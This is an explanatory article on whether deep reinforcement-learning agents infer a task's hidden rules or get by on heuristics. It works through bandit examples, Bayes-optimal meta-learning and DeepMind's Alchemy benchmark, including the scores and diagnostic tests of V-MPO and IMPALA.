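# Do deep reinforcement-learning agents learn the hidden structure of a task or get by on heuristics?

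## Hidden structure, heuristics, and why a score cannot tell them apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The method has produced strong players of chess, Go and real-time strategy games.

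Many tasks have rules that the agent cannot observe. For example, whether a slot machine pays out depends on a setting inside the cabinet. The hidden rules that determine what actions do are the task's latent causal structure, and a player can only infer them from the effects of those actions. An agent can earn reward by working out the rules, but it can often earn nearly as much from a habit that works fairly well whatever the rules are. The score alone does not show which the agent did. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a video game designed to distinguish the two cases.

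### States, policies and memory

In *Learning latent structure*, Gershman and Niv (2010) break a standard reinforcement-learning problem into four parts: the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, a transition function that describes how each action changes the state, and a reward function that gives the reward at each state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible. An episode is one complete run of the task.

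Model-based methods use the transition and reward functions to look ahead, as a chess program does. Model-free methods instead estimate from experience how much reward tends to follow each action, or adjust the policy directly. "Model-free" describes how a network is trained, and the trained network may still behave as though it plans.

In textbook versions of the problem, the agent sees the whole state. Under partial observability, it sees only part of the state, such as the payments but not the setting inside the cabinet. The latest observation is then a poor guide to action, so the agent needs memory. A recurrent network carries a block of numbers through the episode and, at each step, combines it with the new observation to produce an action and an updated block. A transformer, the other common design, keeps a record of past observations and learns which ones to weigh when it picks the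 next action.

### Learning across many tasks

An agent that trains on a single slot machine learns that machine. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) instead trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns each new one faster. The set of related tasks, with their probabilities, is called the task distribution.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple family of this kind. The agent chooses between two levers, or arms, in what researchers call a bandit problem. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A coin flip at the start of each episode decides which is which, and the agent isn't told the result.

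Training has two loops. In the slow loop, which runs across episodes, the training algorithm draws a task, lets the agent play it, and adjusts the weights to earn more reward over all the tasks drawn. The fast loop runs within a single episode. The network's memory starts blank and changes as the network receives its own last action and the resulting reward as inputs. After training, the experimenters freeze the weights, so any improvement within a new episode must come from the memory, which has in effect become a second learning procedure. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward input, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance.

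The procedure in memory can be quite different from the one that trained the agent. In another experiment, the agent chose among eleven arms. Nine gave a reward of 1, and one, in a random position, gave 5. The eleventh never gave more than 1, but the exact size of its reward indicated the position of the arm worth 5. A first pull on that informative arm yields 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a guess among the other ten. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once, then pulled the arm worth 5 for the rest of the five-step episode. General-purpose bandit algorithms, which don't use the link between the arms, did worse.

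### What ideal meta-training would produce

The two loops have a natural reading in terms of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, work it out. Write θ for the hidden parameters of a task and P(θ) for the frequency with which training serves up each value. Meta-training looks for the policy with the best average result over tasks drawn from P(θ). The network never receives θ. If two tasks have produced exactly the same history h of actions and observations so far, the network is in the same memory state in both and must respond in the same way. The best response is therefore the one that does best on average over all the tasks that could have produced h, each weighted by how often it would be the true source. Those weights are the posterior probabilities:

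P(θ | h) ∝ P(h | θ) × P(θ)

So the slow loop encodes the prior, P(θ), in the weights, and the fast loop computes something equivalent to the posterior in memory. The network's memory only has to distinguish histories that require different behaviour, so the network need not carry out the formula explicitly.

The simplest example is coin tossing. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely before the first toss. After n tosses and k heads, the probability that the next toss is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so an ideal predictor needs only the number of heads and the number of tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on ten-toss sequences and plotted its memory states. The states formed a lattice much like the one those two counts would form, though the training procedure contained no instruction to count.

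An agent is Bayes-optimal if it always acts to maximise expected reward under the correct prior and posterior, which means that no other agent with the same information does better on average. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained networks become Bayes-optimal on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all 20 steps long and simple enough for the optimum to be computed. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents.

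Mikulik and colleagues also compared the memory states of the networks and the optimal agent. They learned a translation from one agent's states to the other's and checked whether the translated states still gave the right outputs. The optimal agent reproduced the networks' outputs well. The match in the other direction was looser, probably because the networks store more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads may leave different traces although they call for the same forecast. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that translated well, seemingly because a large random network gives nearly every history its own pattern of activity. Finding information in an agent's memory is therefore not by itself evidence of learning, since it can be there before the agent has learned to use it.

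The derivation describes a limit in which training finds the best possible policy. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption". Whether it holds depends on the architecture, the optimiser, the memory size and the task family. In the worst case, the number of distinct histories the network must tell apart grows exponentially with episode length. Mikulik and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, and they leave open what kind of inferior solution appears otherwise. The theory is therefore not evidence that any particular agent infers hidden rules, and on a hard task this still has to be shown.

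Even a Bayes-optimal agent is optimal only for the distribution it trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on bandits with two opposed arms, whose payoff probabilities summed to one, and others on bandits whose arms had unrelated probabilities. Agents trained on unrelated arms did worse on opposed arms than agents trained on opposed arms, and training on opposed arms hurt performance on unrelated ones.

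### Structure learning, heuristics and shortcuts

Structure learning means acquiring the regularities that a family of tasks shares, so that a few observations identify the rules of a new one. In the bandit with payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1, the regularity is that when one arm has the high payoff, the other has the low one. Latent-state inference means using that structure to work out which of the possible hidden rule sets is in force in each episode, here whether the good arm is on the left or the right. Gershman and Niv make the same distinction for brains. They wrote that neuroscientists had studied extensively how a brain infers a hidden cause under a structure it already assumes, but that the discovery of the structure itself "remains mysterious".

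The idea has a longer history in cognitive science. *Structure learning in action* (Braun, Mehring and Wolpert, 2010) connects it to "learning to learn", in which practice on a set of examples speeds up learning of similar tasks. *The discovery of structural form* (Kemp and Tenenbaum, 2008) gives an influential formal account. As Holyoak (2008) explains in *Induction as model selection*, Kemp and Tenenbaum's program compares several abstract forms, such as a chain, a tree or a set of separate clusters, and many specific structures of each form. It scores each candidate by how well it accounts for the data, with a penalty for complexity, and keeps the most probable. It recovers a tree from the features of animals and a chain from the votes of Supreme Court justices. With only a few features per animal, it selects separate clusters, and it switches to a tree as more features are added.

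Holyoak also cautioned that a structure can fit an animal's behaviour without existing in its mind. Primatologists can write down the dominance order that describes how a troop of monkeys deal with one another, but it is doubtful that the monkeys represent it explicitly. The same doubt applies to trained networks.

People do seem to learn whether two options are coupled. Acuña and Schrater (2010), in *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making*, had volunteers play 32 two-option gambling tasks. In half of them the options were unrelated, and in the other half they were coupled, so that one option would pay exactly when the other would not. Nobody told the players which kind they faced. Their choices came close to those of an ideal learner that starts out unsure whether the options are coupled and infers it from the outcomes.

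A structure-blind heuristic is a policy that earns reward without representing or using the hidden rules. One example is the rule "repeat an arm that gave a reward, leave an arm that didn't", applied to the 0.9 and 0.1 arms. It stores only the last action and its outcome. From the second pull on, it pulls the good arm 90% of the time, because it stays on the good arm with probability 0.9 and leaves the poor arm with probability 0.9. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 per pull, compared with 0.5 for random pulling and 0.9 for perfect knowledge of the good arm. The rule therefore achieves four fifths of the possible improvement over random pulling without estimating the value of either arm.

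A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what makes the action right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes changed places it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the corners and ignored the shapes. Rats also used a shortcut in one maze experiment, where they appeared to distinguish colours, which their eyes can hardly do, but were actually smelling the paint.

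Geirhos and colleagues point out that a test drawn from the training distribution cannot show whether a model relies on shape or corner, because the two cues agree on every example. The standard remedy is to test on data where they disagree. This exposes shortcuts, which fail when the cue no longer matches the right answer, but it can miss structure-blind heuristics. The repeat-or-leave rule doesn't depend on anything specific to one episode, so it does as well on a new pair of arms as on any pair in training. Good results on unseen tasks are therefore no evidence that an agent isn't using it.

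Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, make a similar argument about meta-RL. Several strategies can do well on held-out tasks from a structured family, so success on those tasks does not show that the agent learned the structure. Geirhos and colleagues suggest a default for such cases, adapted from Morgan's Canon in animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result. This sensibly places the burden of proof on those who claim the high-level ability, but it cannot show which explanation is correct when both fit.

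### One failed pull and a sure payment

In the two-armed task, a score can completely hide whether an agent has learned the task's structure. Suppose one agent, the opposed-arms agent, correctly believes that one arm succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A second, the independent-arms agent, believes that each arm is separately good or poor, with even odds. Both agents try arm A, and it fails.

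A poor arm fails nine times as often as a good one, so after A's failure both agents put the probability that A is poor at 0.9. Both value another pull on A at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The opposed-arms agent also infers that B is good with probability 0.9, so it values a pull on B at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The independent-arms agent learns nothing about B from A's failure and still values a pull on B at 0.5. Both agents switch to B because 0.82 and 0.5 both exceed 0.18.

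More pulls do not help tell the two agents apart. Each success multiplies the odds that an arm is good by nine, and each failure divides them by nine, so the independent-arms agent prefers the arm with the higher count of successes minus failures. The opposed-arms agent treats a failure on one arm as a success on the other, which leads it to prefer the same arm. If both agents always take the arm they value more and break ties in the same way, they make the same choice after every possible history and earn the same reward in episodes of any length. Although the independent-arms agent is wrong about how the arms are related, it earns the highest reward available, because with opposed arms every pull is equally informative and there is nothing to gain from exploring.

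Scores sometimes separate such agents, as they did when Wang and colleagues compared agents trained on opposed arms with agents trained on unrelated arms. The unrelated arms could have any payoff probability from 0 to 1. A good policy for those arms weighs the evidence differently, so it earns less reward when the arms are opposed. But the experimenters had both kinds of agent to compare and knew how each was trained, while someone with one agent and one score has neither advantage.

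The two agents act differently if, after A's single failure, the last decision of the episode includes a sure payment of 0.6 as an alternative to either arm. The opposed-arms agent still pulls B, which it values at 0.82, while the independent-arms agent values B at 0.5 and takes the payment. This is a performance probe, meaning a measurement or altered condition on which structure-using and structure-blind agents should behave differently. It works because the choice now depends on the value of B. The agents already disagreed about that value, but the disagreement had not affected their actions.

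Both agents would choose B over an offer below 0.5, and both would accept an offer above 0.82, so only offers between those values can distinguish them. The offer also has to come at the last decision. If two decisions were left and the offer were open for both, the independent-arms agent would do slightly better to try B first and take the payment only if B failed. That plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.21, against 1.20 for taking the payment twice, so its first choice would again match the other agent's. A trained network would also need some experience of sure payments, or its response to one might mean nothing.

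The probe also assumes that the agents maximize average reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) stresses that Bayes-optimal agents are risk-neutral, and it proposes methods that produce agents that are not. A cautious agent might take the sure 0.6 even if it had learned the structure correctly. To check for this, an experimenter can make B the first arm pulled, have it succeed once, and then make the same offer. Both agents now value B at 0.82 on direct evidence, so an agent that still prefers the sure 0.6 is avoiding risk, and its earlier choice is weak evidence about whether it learned the structure.

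Real probes raise the same difficulty, though less neatly. Wang and colleagues used the two-step task from neuroscience, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two later states and occasionally to the other. Only one of those states offers a good reward. When an unlikely transition leads to a reward, a simple model-free learner tends to repeat its first choice, while a planner that uses the transition probabilities switches to the other choice, which is more likely to lead back to the rewarding state. The meta-trained agent showed the planner's pattern, although its weights came from model-free training. Wang and colleagues noted that the pattern had other possible interpretations. The result ruled out the simple learner, but it did not rule out a more sophisticated heuristic, not included in the comparison, that might produce the same choices.

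## The Alchemy game and the scores of two trained agents

In the two-armed task, an agent can misjudge how the arms are related without losing any reward. To distinguish structure learning from habit, a game needs hidden rules that are worth many points to learn, and researchers must be able to calculate how many. Wang and colleagues, at the AI laboratory DeepMind, designed Alchemy to meet both conditions. In their view, earlier tasks for meta-RL met only one, since researchers can calculate the best possible play in bandit problems but these have very little structure, while collections of Atari games have plenty of structure but are too opaque for anyone to work out what an ideal learner would score.

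### Stones, potions and a cauldron

An Alchemy episode has ten trials. Each trial starts with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron on a table. The stones vary in size, colour and shape, and each has a marker whose brightness shows its current value: −3, −1, +1 or +15 points. The potions come in six colours. When a stone touches a potion, the potion disappears, and the stone's appearance and value may change. To collect a stone's points, the player has to drop it into the cauldron before the trial ends. Stones left on the table score nothing, so the player can avoid losing points by leaving negative stones there.

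The potions' effects depend on the chemistry, a hidden set of rules that the game draws at random for each episode and keeps for all ten trials. Each trial brings new stones and potions, so knowledge of the chemistry is all a player can usefully carry from one trial to the next.

### The chemistry as a cube

A chemistry can be pictured as a cube. Each of the eight corners is a state that a stone can be in, and each edge is a change that a potion can make. Three hidden coordinates, c = (c₁, c₂, c₃), give a stone's corner, and each coordinate is either −1 or +1. A potion's effect p has +1 or −1 in one position and 0 in the other two. If G is the set of edges that exist in the current chemistry, the stone's new state c′ is:

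c′ = c + 2p, if G contains the edge from c to c + 2p

c′ = c, otherwise

A potion moves the stone along one axis of the cube, in one direction. It has no effect if the stone is already at that end of the axis or if the edge it would follow is missing.

The stone's value R also depends on its corner:

R(c) = 15, if c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 3

R(c) = c₁ + c₂ + c₃, otherwise

One corner is therefore worth +15, three are worth +1, three are worth −1 and one is worth −3. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) point out in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* that the +15 corner has only +1 corners as neighbours, and the −3 corner has only −1 corners. On a complete cube, the player can therefore tell from the marker how many steps a stone is from the +15 corner, but not which potions would take it there. Nearly all the points come from the last step. Three stones at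 +1 score 3 points in total, while a single stone at +15 scores 15.

The player sees the stone's features but not its coordinates. In the simplest chemistries, each coordinate corresponds to one feature. The first might be colour, with purple at −1 and blue at +1. In the others, the game rotates the cube 45 degrees about one axis before assigning appearances. A step along that axis still changes only one feature, but a step along either of the other two changes two at once. In an example from Saha and colleagues, a yellow potion shifts a stone's size and roundness by one level each, and a pink potion changes only its colour.

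Missing edges also follow a pattern, because they come from preconditions, which are rules such as "colour changes only on round stones". Each precondition removes two of the four parallel edges in one direction. The game uses at most three preconditions and only combinations that keep the cube connected, so every stone can still reach the top if the right potions are available. This leaves 109 possible sets of edges.

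There are 109 × 48 × 32 = 167,424 possible chemistries, because each combines three independent choices. The first is one of the 109 sets of edges. The second is how potion colours match moves, which has 48 options (six ways to assign the three colour pairs to the three axes, times eight ways to decide which colour of each pair moves a stone up). The third is how corners match appearances, which has 32 options (four orientations of the cube times eight combinations of reflections).

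Some of these chemistries are more common than others. The game first picks the number of preconditions, from zero to three with equal probability, and then picks a set of edges with that many preconditions. Only the complete cube has no preconditions, so it appears in a quarter of episodes even though it accounts for less than 1% of the chemistries.

### What stays the same in every episode

Wang and colleagues list five regularities that hold whatever the chemistry:

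1. Within an episode, stones that look alike have the same value and react in the same way to potions. Potions of the same colour have the same effects.
2. Only eight stone appearances occur in an episode, one for each corner of the cube, and potions move stones only along its edges.
3. Each potion colour works in one direction only, along parallel edges.
4. The colours form fixed pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise.
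5. Some edges may be missing, but only in the patterns that preconditions produce.

An agent can learn these regularities over many episodes, which would be structure learning in the sense used here. Using them to work out the current chemistry would be latent-state inference. A player who relied only on the first regularity would have to try all 48 combinations of six colours and eight appearances. A player who used all of them could, on a complete cube, predict all 48 results from three potions that visibly change a stone, one from each colour pair. Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, similarly describe the constraints as opportunities to discard possible causal links quickly.

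### A few moves in one chemistry

In one possible chemistry, the best stone is large, blue and pointy, and the worst is small, purple and round. The green potion turns purple stones blue, the yellow makes small stones large, and the turquoise makes round stones pointy. The red, orange and pink potions reverse these changes, respectively. The only precondition is that a stone must be round to change colour.

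The player starts with a small purple round stone, worth −3. A green potion turns it blue and raises its value to −1. A player who knows the game's regularities learns from this one move that blue is better than purple, that green potions never change size or shape, and that red potions turn blue stones purple. A yellow potion then makes the stone large, raising its value to +1, and a turquoise potion makes it pointy, raising its value to +15. The player drops it into the cauldron.

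The next stone is large, purple and pointy. It is worth +1 and seems to need only a green potion, which should work on a purple stone. Green does nothing, so the player can conclude that an edge is missing. Green worked on a small round stone but not on this large pointy one, so the potion may work only if the stone is round, small or both.

Suppose the player tries pink. The stone becomes round and its value drops to −1. Green now works on it, which shows that size doesn't matter, and the value returns to +1. Turquoise then raises it to +15. The shortest route to the maximum value began with a drop, so a player who accepted only immediate improvements would have missed it.

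The second stone took four potions, one of them wasted. If a stone like it appears in a later trial, the informed player uses only the pink, green and turquoise potions.

### The 3D game and the symbolic version

The full version of Alchemy is a first-person 3D video game. The agent receives a 96-by-72-pixel colour image and information about its hand, such as whether it is holding anything. It has to walk around, pick up stones and carry them to potions or to the cauldron. A trial lasts 60 seconds at 30 frames a second. The agents chose a new action every four frames, or 450 times per trial.

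Symbolic Alchemy keeps the chemistry but removes the need to see and move around. The agent receives a list of numbers that describes all the stones and potions. At each step, it can put a stone into a potion or the cauldron, or do nothing. A trial has 20 steps. Using all twelve potions and depositing all three stones takes 15, so the agent runs out of time only if it wastes more than five.

With both versions, the researchers can check whether a poor score comes from the difficulty of the hidden rules or of handling objects in a 3D room.

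### Three reference agents

Wang and colleagues wrote three programs by hand as reference points for the agents' scores. The first, the ideal observer, is programmed with the process by which the game generates chemistries. It maintains a belief state, which lists the chemistries that are still possible given its observations and the probability of each. Potions have no random effects, so each result rules out every chemistry that would have produced a different one.

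To choose an action, the ideal observer considers every available pairing of a stone with a potion. It works out which results the remaining chemistries allow and how probable each one is. For each result, it imagines the new stones, the remaining potions and the updated belief state, and then repeats the calculation from there until the end of the trial. Write b for the belief state, o for a possible result and V for the most points obtainable, on average, from a given position. The two kinds of action then have these values:

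value of using a potion = Σ P(o | b) × V(position after o), summed over the possible results

value of depositing a stone = R(stone) + V(position without that stone)

The ideal observer takes the action with the highest value. The calculation includes the updated belief state, so using a potion has a higher value if it reveals something useful for later moves in the same trial.

The ideal observer searches only to the end of the current trial, because searching over a whole episode would take too much computation. It therefore assigns no value to using a potion to gain knowledge for later trials, so its score isn't, strictly speaking, the highest attainable. Wang and colleagues argue that the shorter search loses little, because one trial usually narrows down the possibilities a great deal.

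Their second program, the oracle, receives the full chemistry at the start and searches over all the actions in each trial, so no player can beat its average. It scores 288.5 points per episode, against 284.4 for the ideal observer. Planning over the whole episode could therefore add only about 4 points to the ideal observer's score. The small gap also means that a player who reasons ideally about what it sees loses few points by having to discover the chemistry. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the game is a limited test of extended exploration.

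Even the oracle scores well below 450, the total for three stones of maximum value in each of ten trials. Since the oracle knows every rule, the shortfall must come from trials in which the available potions cannot raise all three stones to that value.

The third program, the random heuristic, provides the low end of the scale. It picks a stone and applies random potions until the stone reaches +15, then puts it in the cauldron and starts on another. When the potions run out, it deposits any stone with a positive value. The published pseudocode differs slightly because it picks a stone at random before every move. In both versions, the program reads the value markers but has no memory and no information about what the colours do.

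Using potions at random is wasteful. On a complete cube where all six colours are equally common, a stone at +1 is one step from the top. One colour takes it there, two make it worse, and three do nothing. Allowing for the steps back, it takes 14 random potions on average to finish the stone, and a trial has only twelve. A player who knows the chemistry needs just one potion of the right colour, and about 89% of trials have at least one.

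Without any knowledge of the rules, the heuristic still averages 145.7 points per episode, which is roughly one finished stone per trial and about half the ideal observer's score.

### V-MPO, IMPALA and their training

Wang and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement-learning agents that had done well on other tasks, both with model-free training. The first combined a six-layer transformer with V-MPO, a training method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. The second was IMPALA, a system in which many copies of an agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner. IMPALA's memory was a recurrent network and was not cleared between trials, so the agent could in principle use what it had learned earlier in the episode.

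Both agents trained for 20 billion steps. In the 3D game this came to 4.44 million episodes, enough to encounter each chemistry about 27 times on average. Wang and colleagues report one billion episodes for the symbolic game, but 20 billion steps at 200 steps per episode would make only 100 million. The researchers then froze the weights and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes.

In the 3D game, neither agent could get above zero by ordinary training. Both needed kickstarting, a technique from *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) in which a new network, the student, gets help from one that is already trained, the teacher. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, and kickstarting adds a term to it:

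total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × disagreement with the teacher

The disagreement measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's in situations the student reaches through its own play. The weight λ sets how strongly the teacher's example counts. Unlike in pure imitation, the student can do better than the teacher because it is still trained to maximise its own reward.

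For Alchemy, the preliminary training used a single fixed chemistry, with extra rewards for using potions. Wang and colleagues set λ to zero after 500 million steps, so the agents trained on reward without a teacher for the remaining 97.5% of training. The symbolic V-MPO agent trained from scratch with no teacher and ended up with almost the same score as the 3D agents, which is some evidence that the preliminary training didn't leave them with a habit of using potions indiscriminately.

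The discount used in training also matters for the 3D scores. It was 0.99 for both agents, so a reward counted for 1% less with each step of delay. If the discount applied at every decision, as is usual, a reward 450 decisions away counted for about 1% of its original value, and the 3D agents had almost no incentive to experiment for the sake of the next trial. In the symbolic game, where a trial has 20 steps, a reward one trial away would keep 82% of its value. But short-sightedness is a weak explanation for a low score in either version, since the ideal observer doesn't look beyond the current trial either.

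### The scores

The table gives the mean score per episode, with its standard error, for the trained agents and the reference programs. The last column shows the share of the gap between the random heuristic's score and the ideal observer's score that each agent closed.

| Agent | Episode score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, 3D | 140.2 ± 1.5 | −4.0% |
| V-MPO, 3D | 156.2 ± 1.6 | 7.6% |
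| V-MPO, symbolic | 155.4 ± 1.6 | 7.0% |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 ± 1.5 | 0% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 ± 1.6 | 100% |
| Oracle | 288.5 ± 1.5 | 103% |

For symbolic V-MPO, the calculation is (155.4 − 145.7) / (284.4 − 145.7) = 9.7 / 138.7, or about 7%. The agent's raw score is 55% of the ideal observer's, but the random heuristic gets 51% without knowing any of the rules, so most of that 55% is not evidence of structure learning.

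IMPALA did slightly worse than the heuristic. The 3D scores are a little hard to compare with the reference scores, because the reference programs never have to walk across a room or pick up a stone. Symbolic V-MPO didn't have to do these things either, yet it did no better than 3D V-MPO, so seeing and moving were not V-MPO's only difficulties.

V-MPO's lead over the heuristic is small, at 9.7 points, but chance variation among the test episodes doesn't easily explain it. The lead is more than four times the combined standard error of the two scores, which is about 2.2. These errors measure variation across the 1,000 episodes but not between training runs, and a network retrained from a different random start can score differently. Wang and colleagues trained five to eight copies per condition and plotted them separately, but the errors in their score table do not include the differences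 between copies.

Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* that the original agents "did not significantly outperform" the heuristic, but they didn't name a statistical test. Wang also co-authored that paper. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since the lead of 9.7 points over ten trials is less than the value of one finished stone.

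*How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* (2021) reran the two reference programs and obtained 146.07 for the random heuristic and 284.42 for the ideal observer, so the scale is reproducible. In episodes where the cube had no missing edges, the scores were 172.11 and 313.31. Both programs gained by a similar amount, so the large advantage of knowing the rules doesn't depend on the chemistries in which a stone must get worse before it gets better.

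The same paper notes that its 1,000 evaluation episodes contain no rotated cubes, although under the published rules three quarters of chemistries should be rotated. The reference scores match closely, so these are probably the episodes Wang and colleagues used. If so, the agents did badly on a test that left out the rotated chemistries, in which some potions change two features at once.

A low score on symbolic Alchemy is more informative than a good score on the two-armed task, because an agent that both inferred the chemistry and planned well with it would score close to 284. V-MPO evidently failed at one or the other. The score does not show which, or whether V-MPO behaved like the random heuristic, so Wang and colleagues ran separate diagnostic tests to find out.

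Wang and colleagues tested only two agents and analysed only V-MPO in depth. Both agents were general-purpose designs built for other tasks, and the researchers tried just two or three values for each training setting they varied. A wider search might have found a better version, and later systems, trained in other ways, have scored much higher. The low scores therefore don't show that deep reinforcement learning in general cannot learn Alchemy's structure.

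Wang and colleagues give no human scores for Alchemy. They report only that, in informal tests, motivated players can develop sophisticated strategies and perform at a high level after enough training. It is therefore unknown how much of the gap between the heuristic and the ideal observer a practised person would close.

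## Tests that showed what the Alchemy agent was not using

Wang and colleagues ran two sets of experiments to find out why V-MPO scored so poorly. In one, they measured how trained agents played. In the other, they trained new copies of V-MPO with extra help to see which kinds raised the score. They focused on V-MPO because it had scored slightly higher than IMPALA.

### Removing vision and movement

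The symbolic version of Alchemy tests whether vision or movement limits an agent's score. An agent held back only by these should score much higher on it than on the 3D game, while one that applies potions at random should improve very little. V-MPO scored no higher on the symbolic version, although it learned that version faster, even without a teacher to start it off.

Wang and colleagues also gave the agent the symbolic list along with the camera image in the 3D game. The agent still had to walk around and carry things, but it no longer needed the image to know which stones and potions were on the table. Its score stayed close to the random heuristic's.

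When the researchers looked through recorded symbolic games, the agent seemed to be dipping stones into potions more or less at random until a high value turned up. They then looked for measurements that could confirm this impression.

### Potion use from the first trial to the last

A player who learns the chemistry should need fewer potions as the episode goes on. Early potions are partly experiments, and some do nothing or make a stone worse. By the tenth trial, the player knows what each colour does and can take the shortest route. The random heuristic carries nothing over from one trial to the next, so it should use about as many potions in the tenth trial as in the first.

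The ideal observer used fewer potions in the last trial than in the first. V-MPO used more than the ideal observer in the first trial, and Wang and colleagues found no reduction in its potion use by the last.

Potion use is an indirect measure because leftover potions are worth nothing, so a player who knew the chemistry could waste them without losing points. V-MPO had only a slight reason to be quick, because with a discount of 0.99 per step, 15 points collected five steps later still counted for about 14.3 in training. Heavy potion use is therefore more convincing evidence that an agent doesn't know the chemistry when its score is also low.

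Potion use can also stay flat because an agent already knows the chemistry. In a later experiment, the researchers gave a copy of V-MPO the full chemistry. It played efficiently from the start, and its potion use didn't fall over the episode. The unaided V-MPO's potion use was also flat, but higher, so the number of potions used in the first trial matters as much as the change over the episode.

The researchers also sorted moves by their effect on the stone's value, this time in the 3D game with the symbolic list added. In the first trial, many of the ideal observer's potions had no effect, but such moves still help to identify the chemistry. By the last trial, the ideal observer made only moves that changed a stone's value. V-MPO's mix of moves was the same in both trials.

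### What the agent's moves revealed

An agent might fail to adapt simply because its moves produce too little evidence about the chemistry. To check this, Wang and colleagues calculated how many chemistries were still consistent with everything that had happened, both after the first trial and at the end of the episode. They reported the result as posterior entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty:

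posterior entropy = log(number of chemistries still possible)

The 167,424 possible chemistries give an entropy of 17.4 bits at the start of an episode, using base-2 logarithms. Each observation that halves the number of remaining chemistries removes one bit, and the entropy reaches zero when only one is left. The formula weights all remaining chemistries equally, although the game draws some more often than others.

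The calculation uses the exact rules of the game and does not look inside the network. It measures what an ideal reasoner could conclude from the agent's moves, which may be far more than the agent concluded. A player who knows nothing about the hidden structure can therefore score well on this measure, because using potions at random tries many combinations of colour and stone and produces plenty of evidence by accident.

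V-MPO's moves narrowed down the chemistry effectively, yet it kept using too many potions and scoring poorly. The researchers concluded that the agent was failing to use information that its own actions had "inadvertently revealed". The copy that received the full chemistry had no need to experiment, so its moves left more chemistries open than the ideal observer's did, but it scored very well.

The entropy result shows that V-MPO saw enough to identify the chemistry, so a lack of information does not explain its low score. The result does not show whether the agent failed to remember what it saw, failed to draw conclusions from it, or drew conclusions that did not affect its actions.

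### Knowing that potions come in pairs

An agent that has learned Alchemy's fixed pairs of opposite potions can infer the effect of a colour it has never tried. The number of trials this saves is easiest to calculate on a complete cube, for a player who already knows which appearance belongs to which corner, because the only unknown is then which colour makes which of the six possible moves.

A player who knows the pairs has 48 possible mappings to consider, the same 48 used to count the chemistries. A player who treats the six colours as separate has 6! = 720. The table shows how many mappings remain for each player as they see one colour from each pair change a stone.

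| Colours seen so far | Mappings left, pairs known | Mappings left, colours treated as separate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 720 |
| Green | 8 | 120 |
| Green, orange | 2 | 24 |
| Green, orange, pink | 1 | 6 |

After three colours, the player who knows the pairs can predict everything. The other player knows that red, yellow and turquoise make the three remaining moves, but not which colour makes which move.

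Suppose the best stone is large, blue and pointy. The player has seen green turn a purple stone blue, orange make a large stone small, and pink make a pointy stone round. The last stone is small, blue and pointy and worth +1, so it only needs to become large. The remaining potions are one red, one yellow and one turquoise. A player who knows which colours reverse each other picks yellow, because it reverses orange, and gets a stone worth +15. A player who doesn't know this has a one-in-three chance of picking the right potion. A wrong guess either turns the stone purple, which lowers its value to −1, or does nothing.

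Wang and colleagues used differences of this kind to test what V-MPO knew. They wrote two simple models of a player, following a method that cognitive scientists use to study human decisions. Both models keep track of which chemistries are still possible, look one move ahead, and value each move by the total points of the stones that would result. One model uses the potion pairs when it updates its beliefs, and the other ignores them. Each model then turns its values into choice probabilities with a softmax function, which in its usual form is:

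P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′))

Q(a) is the value of move a, and the sum covers all available moves. A higher β means the player chooses the highest-valued move more reliably. The researchers fitted both models to each agent's recorded moves and compared the probabilities the two models gave those moves.

In the example with one stone and three potions, the model with pairs assigns a value of 15 to yellow, 1 to turquoise and −1 to red. If β is 0.2, it predicts a probability of about 91% that the player chooses yellow. The model without pairs assigns each colour a value of (15 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 5, so it predicts a probability of one third for each. If an agent chooses yellow in ten such situations, that record is about 22,000 times as probable under the model with pairs as under the model without them.

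An agent that chooses at random produces the opposite result. If it picks each colour once in three such situations, those choices are about 20 times less probable under the model with pairs than under the model without them, because the model with pairs gives yellow a high probability every time. A better fit for the model without pairs is therefore evidence that an agent doesn't use the pairs, but not that it carefully tracks six separate colours, since random choices also fit that model better.

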